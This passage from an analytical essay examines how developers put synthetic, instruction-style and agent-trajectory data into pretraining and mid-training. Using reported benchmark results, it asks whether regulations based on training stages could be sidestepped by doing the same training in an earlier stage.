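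By the end of 2024 this approach had reached ordinary pretraining scale. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens, of which 40 per cent were synthetic text and another 15 per cent were web pages rewritten by models. After post-training, phi-4 solved 82.6 per cent of the coding problems in HumanEval. To address concerns about contamination, its developers improved their filtering and tested the model on American school mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after they had collected the data. It outscored much larger models on these tests, which is good evidence of its mathematical ability but doesn't settle whether contamination raised its coding score.

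Abdin and colleagues give two reasons for preferring synthetic text. First, a person's written solution may open with the final answer, which a model predicting text from left to right cannot work out at that point. A model's solution avoids this problem because the model produced each token from the ones before it. Second, if a fact appears only in forum posts, a pretrained model will assign it a low probability of coming up in a chat, so the developers rewrote such facts in the style of a chat assistant. This bears directly on the boundary between stages, because it used pretraining to prepare the model for the format that post-training would later require.

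Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone, and it scored 14.8 points lower than its predecessor on a test of factual trivia. They kept web text in the final mixture partly for that reason.

### What open recipes include

Companies seldom publish their corpora, but some open projects list theirs in detail. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on a model from the chip company NVIDIA, sorts the pretraining corpus into fifteen categories. Three consist of synthetic data in the style of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one each for science and mathematics, code, and general subjects. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA put reasoning data into this part of the corpus because earlier experiments found it effective, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) keeps the three categories. NVIDIA has released one of these datasets under a name that includes both stages,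 Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1.

Soofi, an open model for German and English, reuses much of this material. Its report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), lists Soofi's shares alongside NVIDIA's. Soofi's three categories total about 3.2 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, lists instruction data and "thinking" traces (written-out reasoning from other models) in a mid-training mixture of 100 billion tokens.

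*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is the largest and most recent fully open recipe. It describes six models, four of which share a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The project generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, including worked reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems and 259 million programming tasks. One dataset, "Pretrain-Behaviors", contains examples of planning or weighing alternatives. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model used 330 billion tokens. Soofi's pretraining contains nearly ten times as much fine-tuning-style text.

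| Recipe | Stage | Kind of text | Share of the stage's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdin and colleagues (phi-4) | Pretraining | Synthetic text; rewritten web pages | 40%; 15% |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Pretraining | Fine-tuning-style data: science and mathematics; code; general | 11.1%; 3.3%; 0.2% |
| *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Soofi) | Pretraining | The same three categories | 10.3%; 1.5%; 2.0% |
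| *Olmo 3* | Mid-training | Instructions; thinking traces | 6.1%; at least 7.5% |
| *K2-Horizon* | Pretraining | Problem-solving with written reasoning | Nearly 17% |

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) pretrained models only on instructions and answers. They turned about 18 million real queries into templates and matched these to web documents, which gave them more than a billion pairs. After 300 billion tokens, a model with 1.8 billion parameters scored 33.0 per cent on a set of benchmark questions, compared with 24.0 for standard pretraining on the source documents. In a smaller comparison, training on their pairs gave a score of 31.7 per cent, compared with 19.8 for those of Cheng and colleagues. The test suits a model that has seen only questions and answers, and Patel and colleagues concede that standard pretraining is probably better at predicting ordinary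 text. They call their method pretraining with the instruction-tuning objective. All of this training would count as pretraining under a definition based on order, but none of it would under one based on the objective.

### Base models that answer questions

Developers normally use a chat template, a fixed pattern of labels and special markers around the text, to show a chat model where the user's message ends and the reply should begin. In theory, base models have not learned to use one. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no template and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so Liu and colleagues called it a "nearly pure" base model.

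Adding a template to the question lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores. The model averaged 38.2 per cent across five mathematics benchmarks with the question alone, 26.5 per cent with Qwen's own template, and zero with the template DeepSeek had used for its R1-Zero model.

Liu and colleagues were interested in this because many researchers had used these models to study RL "from a base model", without fine-tuning it first. Alibaba had included question-and-answer pairs from a chat model in the pretraining of Qwen2.5-Math, so Liu and colleagues inferred that the developers might have joined each question directly to its answer, with no markers, and trained on the result as plain text. If so, they wrote, the base models are already "SFT-like". *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes the instruction-following of Qwen2.5 base models to extensive synthetic data in pretraining.

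This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside Alibaba can confirm it without the corpus. The questions all came from mathematics, where human-written textbooks and exam websites also put solutions directly after problems. A larger share of these pages in the training data might produce some of the same behaviour. Someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the synthetic pairs, to separate the two causes.

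*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, reports a small experiment of this kind. Its corpus, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers that models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million parameters, trained only on SYNTH, followed instructions with no fine-tuning or RL. Two other models differed from it only in their pretraining data, which was Wikipedia itself for one and educational PDF files for the other. Neither gave valid answers to multiple-choice questions until it was fine-tuned, and both then scored 16 to 17 points lower than the SYNTH model. The pretraining data must therefore have caused the difference in behaviour. The result doesn't show what Alibaba did, and a larger model may need less of this kind of data to follow instructions. Patel and colleagues found that even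 their models trained on plain web documents answered reasonably well when the prompt contained the words "Instruction" and "Answer".

Newer models are better at following instructions before post-training. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length. *K2-Horizon* reports an average of 89.9 for its 7B model after mid-training and before any post-training, the same as for Alibaba's post-trained Qwen3.5-9B. The base version of that Qwen model scored 80.4. In 2024 Abdin and colleagues wrote that pretrained models "are not good at instruction following", and phi-4 scored 63.0 on the same benchmark even after post-training. The two reports used different test software, so the comparison is rough. Phi-4 was also trained on plenty of synthetic text, so such text does not automatically teach a model to follow instructions. The kind of synthetic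 text matters, and *K2-Horizon* warns that its mid-trained checkpoints have an advantage over other base models because they have already seen instructions and conversations.

This is a serious problem for a rule that exempts base models on the grounds that they have not yet been trained to follow instructions. *K2-Horizon* calls its mid-trained flagship a base model. Drafters could require that a base model be trained on no instruction data, but then no model built with any recipe in the table would qualify.

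### What the writer passes on

Filtering out instructions would not remove the influence of post-training, because the models that write synthetic text have usually been through it themselves. Next-token training on a model's text is training to imitate that model. Suppose the writer gives each possible next token the probability q, and the new model gives it p. The new model's average loss on the writer's text is then

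L = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) measures how unpredictable the writer's choices are, and training on the text cannot reduce it. D(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the writer's. It is zero only when they are the same, so the new model minimises its loss by copying the writer.

Suppose a writer refuses 90 per cent of dangerous requests, and the choice between refusing and complying is a single token. A new model that also refuses 90 per cent of the time has a loss of 0.33 on that token. One that refuses half the time has a loss of 0.69, and pretraining on the writer's text will push it towards the writer's rate, whether or not anyone labels the text as safety training. SYNTH includes such text deliberately. A fifth of the questions in its main component call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a model that sees only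 confident answers learns to answer confidently every time.

The imitation extends only to situations the text covers. A Python textbook by GPT-3.5 contains few refusals, so phi-1 would have learned little about refusing from it. In *FineInstructions*, at least 80 per cent of each answer is excerpted from the source document, so much of the wording still comes from people. A legal category of "synthetic data" would group these instruction-answer pairs with text that a chat model made up.

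Developers also select which synthetic data to keep. The phi-4 team ran generated code against tests and compared several answers to the same question before accepting one. This resembles the simplest form of RL, except that one model makes the attempts and another learns from them. Selection can also help a student model outperform its teacher. The finished phi-4 scored 56.1 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 50.6 for GPT-4o, which Abdin and colleagues describe as its teacher. Some of that result is due to post-training rather than the pretraining text.

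Under private licences, a developer's obligations can already depend on who wrote the training data. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on NVIDIA's Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, much of which Qwen3 and DeepSeek models wrote. Under NVIDIA's terms, anyone who distributes a model trained on this dataset must meet the redistribution and usage requirements of the Qwen and DeepSeek licences, whatever the developer calls the training stage. A public rule could work the same way where the developer knows who wrote the data, but it would be much harder to apply to model-written pages collected from the open web. It would also leave open whether the computing power used to write the data counts as training.

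### Following an instruction and carrying out a task

Defenders of a stage-based rule can accept all of this and reply that the rule is about agents. A model that answers a mathematics question or keeps to a word limit has taken no action in the world. They can argue that pretraining may now produce a model that responds well to prompts, but that an agent must also choose tools, read the results and persist over many steps, and those skills still come from later training.

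*It's All Training* gives this reply some support. Its base models followed instructions but never issued a tool call. The team then used models to write 532,000 examples of user requests where the right response is either a tool call or no call. It mixed these with the general corpus and continued training for about 1.5 billion tokens, roughly 1 per cent of what the 600-million-parameter model had already been trained on. That model then scored 53.1 per cent on a standard test of tool calls, 3.9 points above a small Google model built for tool calling.

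Learning to follow instructions did not teach the model to use tools. But the team added tool use with the ordinary next-token objective and no RL, which means the base model had needed suitable documents rather than a different training method. The benchmark mostly checks whether a model makes the right tool call, which is far easier than sustaining a repair over hundreds of steps, and the model was tiny by current standards. The tool-calling data has the same format and objective as the rest of SYNTH, and the team notes that a developer could include it in the pretraining mixture from the start, an experiment it left for later work.

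## Agent trajectories in continual pretraining and mid-training

The experiment in *It's All Training* added single tool calls to a very small model. Other developers have put much longer records of agents at work into the stages before post-training. Su and colleagues give the most detailed account in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), which describes the 300-billion-token run used as case B above. Their agent, AgentFounder, does research on the web by searching, opening pages, running code and combining what it finds into an answer. However, much of the text used to prepare it for this work does not record real searches.

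### Agentic text without running an agent

Su and colleagues look for ways to produce agentic data offline because millions of calls to a commercial search engine are expensive. They take facts from web pages, Wikipedia and old search results, and group them by the people, places and organisations they concern. A model then writes questions that combine several facts. In one example, it turns three news items about Paris into a question about an air show. The question identifies the city only by its museum with a pyramid at the entrance, and asks which buyer placed firm orders for as many aircraft as it took options on. The answer is Riyadh Air, and a model would normally have to search for it because the facts are recent.

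For each question, a model writes an analysis, a plan and a first tool call, such as a search query. The record ends there, and nobody executes the call. Su and colleagues justify stopping so early by observing that the quality of an agent's first step correlates strongly with whether it completes the task. Another model checks whether the proposed step would probably turn up the facts behind the question. In a test, half of the records were sound before filtering. The check discarded 43.5 per cent of all the records, and 82 per cent of the rest were sound.

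A second kind of text covers the end of a task. The model first guesses an answer from memory, then receives the relevant facts and corrects its reasoning. Su and colleagues keep the resulting text if the final answer is right. They call both kinds of text "first-order action synthesis".

Their "higher-order" method starts from real trajectories, including ones that earlier post-training had discarded. At each step, a model writes N alternatives to what the agent did. The training text lists all N + 1 options in random order, states which one the agent chose and continues with the real result. A trajectory of K steps therefore contains (N + 1) × K possible actions. The calendar repair from the first section has four steps, so with three alternatives per step the text would contain 16 possible actions. At the second step, the alternatives might include looking up the leap-year rule or asking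 for a more detailed test report. The text would then state that the agent chose to open the calendar file and show the file's contents.

The last line is a verdict on whether the run succeeded. RL would use that verdict as the reward, but here the model only learns to predict it as text. Because the verdict comes after the choices, training also makes the choices in failed runs more likely. Su and colleagues accept this because they fear that using uncertain judgements of individual steps in fine-tuning or RL could make training collapse. An inspector would find no reward in this training run, even though the corpus includes the result of a success check, written in English.

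### What the added stage changed

All of the training used ordinary next-token prediction. The first 200 billion tokens were mainly first-order data and short higher-order records, in inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. For the last 100 billion, Su and colleagues raised the input limit to 128,000 tokens so that long trajectories would not be cut.

To measure the effect, they fine-tuned both the original Qwen3 base model and their version with the added stage on each of three datasets. The datasets combine general conversation and agent trajectories in different ways. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers without the added stage, then with it. BrowseComp consists of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, GAIA of tasks for a general assistant, and Humanity's Last Exam of expert-level questions.

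| Fine-tuning data | BrowseComp, English | BrowseComp, Chinese | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 26.9 → 31.4 | 29.8 → 35.6 | 67.0 → 72.8 | 23.5 → 30.4 |
| Set B | 28.6 → 39.9 | 35.6 → 43.3 | 71.8 → 72.8 | 27.0 → 31.5 |
| Set C | 24.5 → 38.8 | 36.7 → 44.3 | 68.9 → 71.8 | 27.9 → 28.9 |

All twelve comparisons favour the added stage, by about 6 points on average. Some of the differences are tiny. With set B, the gain on GAIA is one question out of 103. A bigger problem is that the original model received no other training in place of the extra 300 billion tokens, so the table doesn't show whether the gains come from agentic data or from more training of any kind. Every model was also fine-tuned afterwards, so the figures measure what the stage adds to post-training.

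In a shorter test, Su and colleagues trained on 50 billion tokens of first-order data alone and then fine-tuned on set A. The English BrowseComp score rose from 26.9 to 31.4 and the GAIA score from 67.0 to 72.8, the same as after the full run. Mixing in higher-order data improved results on the Chinese questions but lowered the GAIA score. Much of the benefit therefore came from text that contained plans, reasoning and unexecuted first calls but no complete trajectories, which a ban on "agent trajectories" might not cover.

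A threshold based on training volume would also have to be low, because nearly half the measured gain came from the first 15 billion tokens of added training. Those tokens raised the average score across several benchmarks, with three attempts per question, by 3.8 points, and the full 315 billion raised it by 8.0.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, from NVIDIA, reports a better-controlled comparison. NVIDIA trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter base model on 100 billion more tokens of code repositories, bug reports, logs and agent trajectories, and another on the same kinds of data without the trajectories. Both copies and the original base model were then fine-tuned identically. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, the base model solved 59.7 per cent, the copy trained without trajectories 60.5 and the copy trained with them 63.5. The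 Terminal-Bench scores, in the same order, were 22.9, 18.5 and 25.1, though NVIDIA warns that these are noisier. Trajectories made up about a tenth of the mixture but accounted for most of the gain.

*MidTool* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addressed the other gap in the Alibaba experiment, the lack of a control trained on ordinary data. It introduced an open corpus of 20.3 billion tokens for teaching general tool use and compared it with about the same amount of Olmo 3's general mid-training mixture. After identical fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 39.7 per cent on a tool-calling benchmark with no mid-training, 43.1 with the general mixture and 50.3 with the tool-use corpus. The general mixture therefore produced about a third of the improvement that the tool-use corpus did.

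Trajectories were not enough by themselves, either. Jiang and colleagues also tested the model on τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles requests from customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The model completed 8.5 per cent of these tasks at the first attempt without mid-training, and 12.2 per cent after mid-training on the complete corpus. When the corpus included only the documents and the trajectories, without the exercises derived from the documents, it completed 4.2 per cent.

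The Chinese delivery company Meituan also used τ²-Bench to compare two mid-training recipes, on a much larger model with 560 billion parameters. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes 500 billion tokens of mid-training with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and another 40 billion with inputs of up to 256,000. Meituan's older recipe aimed at general reasoning, and the new one adds synthetic agent trajectories. The new recipe had the higher pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

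Pass@k suits this stage because it captures tasks that a model solves only occasionally. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the task counts for 0.1 in pass@1 but about 0.65 (1 − 0.9¹⁰) in pass@10. Later RL can build on these occasional successes, but it has no successful attempt to reinforce if the model never solves the task. The finished LongCat model scored 88.2 per cent on τ²-Bench, but by then it had also been through RL in more than 10,000 environments, so the score is weak evidence about the effect of mid-training.

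### Invented histories of finished software

A finished program contains little trace of how its programmers planned it, what they tried and what they had to fix. In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from ByteDance and several universities, used a language model to invent this missing history. They took about 300,000 software projects from GitHub and had the model write an account of agents building each one.

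The model writes each of these accounts in full, including the tool calls and their results, without any agents being run. In each account, a main agent sets out the requirements and decides the order of the files. It hands each file to a sub-agent, which reasons about the task, reads the files it depends on and writes the code. For a small calculator, the sub-agent in charge of the main program first reads the file that defines addition, and then writes a program that imports it. Zeng and colleagues then replace the contents of every file read or written in the account with the real code from an existing program.

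They also improve the invented reasoning. If z is the reasoning and x is the real code that follows, they look for the z that makes

log p(x | z)

as large as possible, which means that the code should be easy to predict for a model that has read the reasoning. A model proposes two rewrites of each step, and a rewrite replaces the original if it makes the code more predictable. They repeat this three times. Zeng and colleagues point out that RL could pursue the same aim, with log p(x | z) as the reward, but they chose the search because RL is complex, expensive and unstable. The score thus selects the text, and the model that later trains on this text never receives a reward.

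In the last step, Zeng and colleagues insert each sub-agent's work at the point where the main agent called for it, which turns the project into one long document in chronological order. An average project grows from about 4,900 tokens of code to 12,100 tokens of history. They leave tool results out of the loss, as developers usually do when fine-tuning agents.

They call training on these documents continual pretraining, and prefer it to fine-tuning because they expect it to tolerate faults in the histories better, since it uses a larger and more varied dataset. The histories inevitably contain errors, because the model hallucinates, and biases, because every project follows the same workflow. The expectation is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, because they vary the data while keeping the training stage fixed.

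The label is also odd because Meta had already trained the starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to follow instructions. A definition based on the order of training would classify this continual pretraining as post-training.

The gains were modest. Each version of the model trained on 20 billion tokens, of which 12 per cent were either raw code or invented histories of the same projects. The model solved 57 of the 164 HumanEval problems with raw code and 61 with the improved histories. On APTBench, which tests separate agent skills such as planning a repair, the averages were 29.0 with raw code, 30.1 with the first version of the histories and 29.7 with the improved version. Differences this small could be noise, so the paper is better evidence of what developers now regard as pretraining data than of how much models learn from it.

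### Three sources of agentic data

These projects get their agentic data from real agent runs, model-written simulations, and procedures in ordinary text, and many combine these sources. The table shows how much of a trajectory is real for each source.

| Source | Task | Actions | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real agent run | Prepared in advance | An agent's own choices | Output of working software |
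| Model-written simulation | A model's invention | A model's invention | A model's invention, sometimes corrected with real files |
| Procedure from ordinary text | Adapted from a document | Adapted from steps that the document describes | A model's invention |

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report by IQuest Research on an open model for command-line work, relies on real runs. Its developers built more than a million tasks from existing code repositories, each task in a container (a sealed environment with the software the task needs). They had an agent attempt every task and kept the valid and complete trajectories for mid-training. NVIDIA's collection also contains more than a million trajectories, with about 30 million tool calls. Real runs are the easiest kind of trajectory for a law to identify, since someone has to operate an agent and the software it acts on.

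Some cases are intermediate, with a simulated customer but tool code that actually runs. For part of its data, Meituan collected existing tool definitions and built small Python environments, with databases, in which those tools could run. It mapped which tools need the output of which others, picked a workable sequence of calls, and then had a model write instructions for a simulated customer who would need that sequence. Meituan checks that running the code leaves the database in the right state.

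*REDSearcher* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the social media company Xiaohongshu and two universities, takes simulation further. Its mid-training has two stages. In the first, which uses inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and no tools, the model learns to find relevant facts among distracting documents and to divide a vague question into smaller goals. In the second, which uses inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, another model generates tools, a request that needs them and the tools' replies. This method would be too expensive and too inconsistent for searches with dozens of steps, so for those the team ran agents on a local copy of Wikipedia and stored web pages.

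After identical fine-tuning, the average score over four benchmarks was 42.8 without mid-training, 44.8 with the first stage of mid-training and 47.4 with both stages. About two fifths of the gain came from the first stage, whose exercises contained no tool calls. A law that defined agentic data by the presence of tool calls would not cover those exercises.

Ordinary text is the largest potential source. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, sampled about 250,000 passages from a web corpus and found explicit procedures with several steps in around 14 per cent of them. One of their examples is the procedure for claiming hospital reimbursement. Their method turns such a passage into a trajectory in four steps:

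1. A model selects passages that describe a procedure.
2. It lists the steps and defines a software tool for each kind of action.
3. A stronger model writes a complete conversation between a user, an agent and the tools, with rules taken from the passage.
4. The model rewrites the conversation to make it harder, for example with vaguer requests and longer chains of tool calls.

A web page that tells patients to find their invoice, complete a form and send it to the insurer could become a conversation in which an agent retrieves the invoice, asks for a missing policy number and submits the claim. Automatic checks then remove badly formed tool calls and any conversation in which the agent uses a value it could not have known.

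Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,000 of these conversations, which raised its score on a test of multi-turn tool use from 28.4 to 44.9 per cent. Several of the researchers work at Meituan, whose LongCat report cites their paper and describes the same kind of conversion for mid-training. The same method therefore supplies data for both fine-tuning and mid-training.

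Procedures from ordinary text are the hardest kind to classify because every large corpus already contains them. At the rate that Xu and colleagues found, a law covering any text that explains how to carry out a task step by step would apply to about 2.1 trillion tokens of a 15-trillion-token corpus, including recipes and tax-return instructions, which nobody would want. The law could instead cover only text that a model has rewritten as a trajectory, but then it would have to specify how much rewriting counts. Without changing the procedure, a developer can add a question about which step comes first (as Cheng and colleagues might have done in 2024), number the steps, give each one the name of a software function, or write out the whole conversation.

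The share of agentic data in the tool-use corpus of Jiang and colleagues depends heavily on how a law defines the term. Of the corpus's 20.3 billion tokens, 1.8 billion are trajectories that come from tool definitions, agent runs and an existing collection. Another 7.7 billion are exercises and short trajectories that a model wrote from web pages, PDF files and code. The other 10.8 billion are the documents themselves, which the researchers selected for their technical and tool-related material. Agentic data make up 9 per cent of the corpus if the law counts only the first group, 47 per cent if it adds the second, and 100 per cent if it also includes the selected documents.

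The format of agent trajectories doesn't determine which training stage they belong to. IQuest Research kept the special markers around reasoning and tool calls, while Jiang and colleagues converted their trajectories to a plain chat layout without them.

Records of human work raise the same difficulty. The largest part of NVIDIA's mixture, 41 per cent, consists of proposed software changes, with the bug report, discussion and revisions included where possible. Like an agent trajectory, each record has a goal, a series of actions and a result. But a model seems to learn less about acting from these records than from agent trajectories, since the version NVIDIA trained without trajectories hardly improved its score on SWE-bench Verified. A drafter could use that result to justify leaving records of human work out of a definition, although it comes from one model and one mixture.

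### Why developers train on trajectories early

Several developers say they lacked suitable data. According to *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*, ordinary text contains very few long interactions with tools, and RL is often inefficient and unstable in a model that has not already learned basic agent behaviour. IQuest Research found that its available trajectories were scarce and came from a narrow range of tasks and environments. Jiang and colleagues add that much of what an agent needs to know about tools is in manuals, code and technical documentation, which are seldom written as demonstrations, so fine-tuning on demonstrations alone would miss much of it.

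Su and colleagues think post-training is overloaded when it starts from a general base model, because the model has to learn what agents do while also learning to match expert demonstrations, and these aims interfere with each other. They report that a model with the added stage reached a loss of 0.795 in fine-tuning, compared with 0.866 for the original. This fits their explanation, though any earlier training on similar text would also lower the loss.

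Chu and colleagues trained their model on simulated tools first to save money. A model trained this way succeeds more often when it starts to use real tools, so the developer pays for fewer failed searches while collecting good trajectories for fine-tuning.

To keep fine-tuning short, NVIDIA moves some of the learning to mid-training. Very long fine-tuning can reduce what a model later gains from RL, and NVIDIA's researchers have seen this in their own models. For the same reason, they limit trajectories to 10 to 15 per cent of the mixture. They considered pretraining a poor place for trajectories because its inputs, 8,000 tokens in NVIDIA's case, are too short for long ones, and because developers usually apply no loss mask there. In their tests, training on tool results made the model worse after fine-tuning, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported a more favourable result.

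These reasons all concern supply, cost or performance, and they would apply even if no law mentioned training stages. They also affect which stage each trajectory is used in. NVIDIA reserves its best trajectories for fine-tuning and uses the rest, including those from older models, in mid-training. Su and colleagues reuse trajectories rejected during post-training, and Zeng and colleagues chose the earlier stage because their data were flawed.

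Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* that agentic continual pretraining and agentic fine-tuning share a training objective but differ in data and purpose. NVIDIA divides the data partly by quality, with the best agent trajectories going to fine-tuning and the rest to mid-training. A rule that barred agent trajectories only from fine-tuning would therefore leave NVIDIA's lower-ranked ones in mid-training.

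## Whether earlier data can replace later training

A rule that bars agent trajectories from fine-tuning but allows them in mid-training fails only if the mid-trained model can do what the rule was supposed to prevent. The argument that developers could avoid such a rule has four premises:

1. The rule covers only a later stage of training.
2. A developer can use the same data in an earlier stage.
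3. The resulting model has the capability that the rule was meant to prevent.
4. Nothing else in the rule applies to that model.

If all four are true, a developer can obey the rule and still build the agent. A lawyer can check what a rule covers by reading it. Alibaba, Meituan and NVIDIA already train on agentic data before post-training. Whether the resulting model has the capability has to be tested, and it may have it only to some degree.

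Earlier data fully replace a restricted stage if a model trained only on them does as well as one that went through that stage. They partially replace it if the model gains only some of the benefit. They can also prepare a model so that a small, permitted amount of later training has more effect. Which of these a developer needs depends on the rule. Preparation is useless under a ban on all post-training, but it could be enough under a ban on RL that still allows fine-tuning, or under a limit on the amount of fine-tuning.

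To test whether earlier data can replace later training, an experiment needs to compare a model with only the earlier data, one with only the later training, one with both and one with neither, but few studies report all four.

### Moving the same trajectories earlier

The closest test of replacement is *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which starts from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models. It ran another company's model, GLM-4.6, as an agent on software tasks with working tests, and collected about 74,000 trajectories. In 18,500 of these, the changed program passed all its tests. Fine-tuning used these successful trajectories, and mid-training used them three times each, along with the failed ones and about 42 billion tokens of Python pull requests (changes programmers propose to a project). The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved.

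| Training | 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training on trajectories, no fine-tuning | 43.7 | 47.1 |
| Mid-training on trajectories and pull requests, no fine-tuning | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| Fine-tuning on successful trajectories, no mid-training | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| Mid-training on trajectories and pull requests, then fine-tuning | 53.6 | 57.8 |

The larger model without any fine-tuning scored within 1.8 points of the version that had only fine-tuning. A ban on fine-tuning with agent trajectories would have lowered this developer's score of 57.8 by 3 points.

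The comparison somewhat favours mid-training, because its data also included failures and pull requests. Without the pull requests, the mid-trained models fell more than 9 points short of the fine-tuned ones. But a rule about agent trajectories would not cover pull requests, so a developer could legally use them to make up most of that difference. Even with pull requests, the models could carry out tasks without fine-tuning only if the mid-training data also included trajectories.

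None of these models went through RL, so the results are direct evidence only about whether earlier data can replace fine-tuning. Kimi-Dev, built on the same 72-billion-parameter base with its own mid-training and RL, allows a rough comparison. After fine-tuning on the same successful trajectories, it solved 56.2 per cent of the tasks, 1.4 points more than the *daVinci-Dev* model that had neither fine-tuning nor RL. But the two models' mid-training data differed, so the comparison can't show how much RL contributed to Kimi-Dev's score.

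Scores in *daVinci-Dev* rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of mid-training steps doubled, and they had not levelled off when training ended. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports a similar logarithmic trend over 340 billion tokens of agentic mid-training, and the gains carried over to the post-trained model.

### Base models at work

In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran six open base models as agents with no post-training. They presented each task as an unfinished log that opened with three steps from an instruction-tuned model's attempt, and the base model continued it from there. Software executed each command and added the output to the log. If the model repeated itself or tried to submit before changing any file, it received one hint.

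The models solved between 4 and 39 per cent of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt, depending on the model and the software that ran it. The layout of the log affected scores so much that a careless test could easily miss what a base model can do. On a sample of 100 tasks, one Qwen3.5 model solved 33 per cent when the log used headings and tags, but 4 per cent when everything had to be in JSON, a strict data format.

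Qin and colleagues also tracked their own 30-billion-parameter model through five stages of pretraining. The second stage included questions, answers and instructions but no trajectories. At the end of it, 97 per cent of the model's tool calls were valid, yet it solved only 10 per cent of the tasks. The third stage added trajectories, and the score rose to 27 per cent as the model began to edit files and run tests far more often. That stage also lengthened the inputs from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the trajectories may not explain all of the improvement.

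Post-trained versions of two of the open models scored higher than their base models. Qwen3.5-35B went from 34 to 49 per cent, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 from 38 to 74. These comparisons are rough, because the post-trained models ran in the ordinary agent software without the borrowed opening steps.

Much of the difference was in persistence. After a failed test, the Qwen base model made another valid edit 32 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the post-trained version. MiMo's base model explicitly submitted a solution in 27 per cent of its runs, compared with 89 per cent after post-training. Persistence despite obstacles is one of the behaviours that worry Bengio and colleagues, so a ban on all post-training would still limit something that concerns its supporters.

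Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for a frontier-scale model trained on large amounts of agentic data without post-training. Developers of these models have little reason to run the experiment, since they want to sell the post-trained version.

### Mathematics, code and science

Researchers have separated the stages more carefully for reasoning than for agent tasks. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) mid-trained seven base models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code and science. They report the whole sequence in detail for three of the models. The table shows the average score over six benchmarks, weighting each subject equally.

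| Model | Base model | After mid-training | After mid-training and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 (8 billion parameters) | 11.2 | 29.5 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 7.5 | 21.1 | 29.7 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 9.2 | 25.1 | 35.1 |

In each case about 60 per cent of the total improvement came before RL began.

Granite scored about 37 points lower in mathematics and 14 points lower in code with RL alone than with both mid-training and RL. Runwal and colleagues tried RL without mid-training on four base models, and three stayed near zero on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students.

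Mid-training changed more than 90 per cent of Granite's weights by at least 1 per cent, while RL changed only about 4 per cent of them by that much. RL made nearly the same small changes in nearly the same places whether it started from the base model or the mid-trained model. But only the mid-trained model improved much, which suggests that the result of RL depends on the model it starts from.

The choice of data also mattered more before RL than during it. After the same RL, Granite scored 52.9 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions when its mid-training had included science, and 35.5 per cent when it had not. Changing the RL data usually moved the overall average by less than 2 points. A rule that regulated only RL data would leave the choice of mid-training data, which had more influence here, to the developer.

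Runwal and colleagues did not fine-tune a version of the model on the same 27 billion tokens, so their results do not show whether the data would have worked as well later in training. The mixture does, however, include a dataset that NVIDIA published as "Nemotron Post-Training v1".

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, varied the data in both pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on an ordinary corpus, and for the other three a fifth of the tokens came from questions with written-out reasoning. They then tested whether more fine-tuning could close the gap for the ordinary model. With twice the fine-tuning data it averaged 34.0 per cent, below the 37.3 of the weakest model with early reasoning data and well below the 51.0 of the strongest. The gap remained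 after RL, where the ordinary model averaged 37.9 and the strongest 56.7.

The experiment doesn't prove that early data are better per token, because doubling the fine-tuning doesn't make it equal in size to the 200 billion tokens of reasoning data that the other models saw in pretraining.

Some of the benefit appeared only after fine-tuning. Two of the models scored 64.1 per cent at the end of pretraining. One of them had also been trained on a small, high-quality collection of reasoning examples, and after identical fine-tuning it scored 4 points higher than the other. A regulator who tested only the base models would have rated them equal.

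### Making a little later training go further

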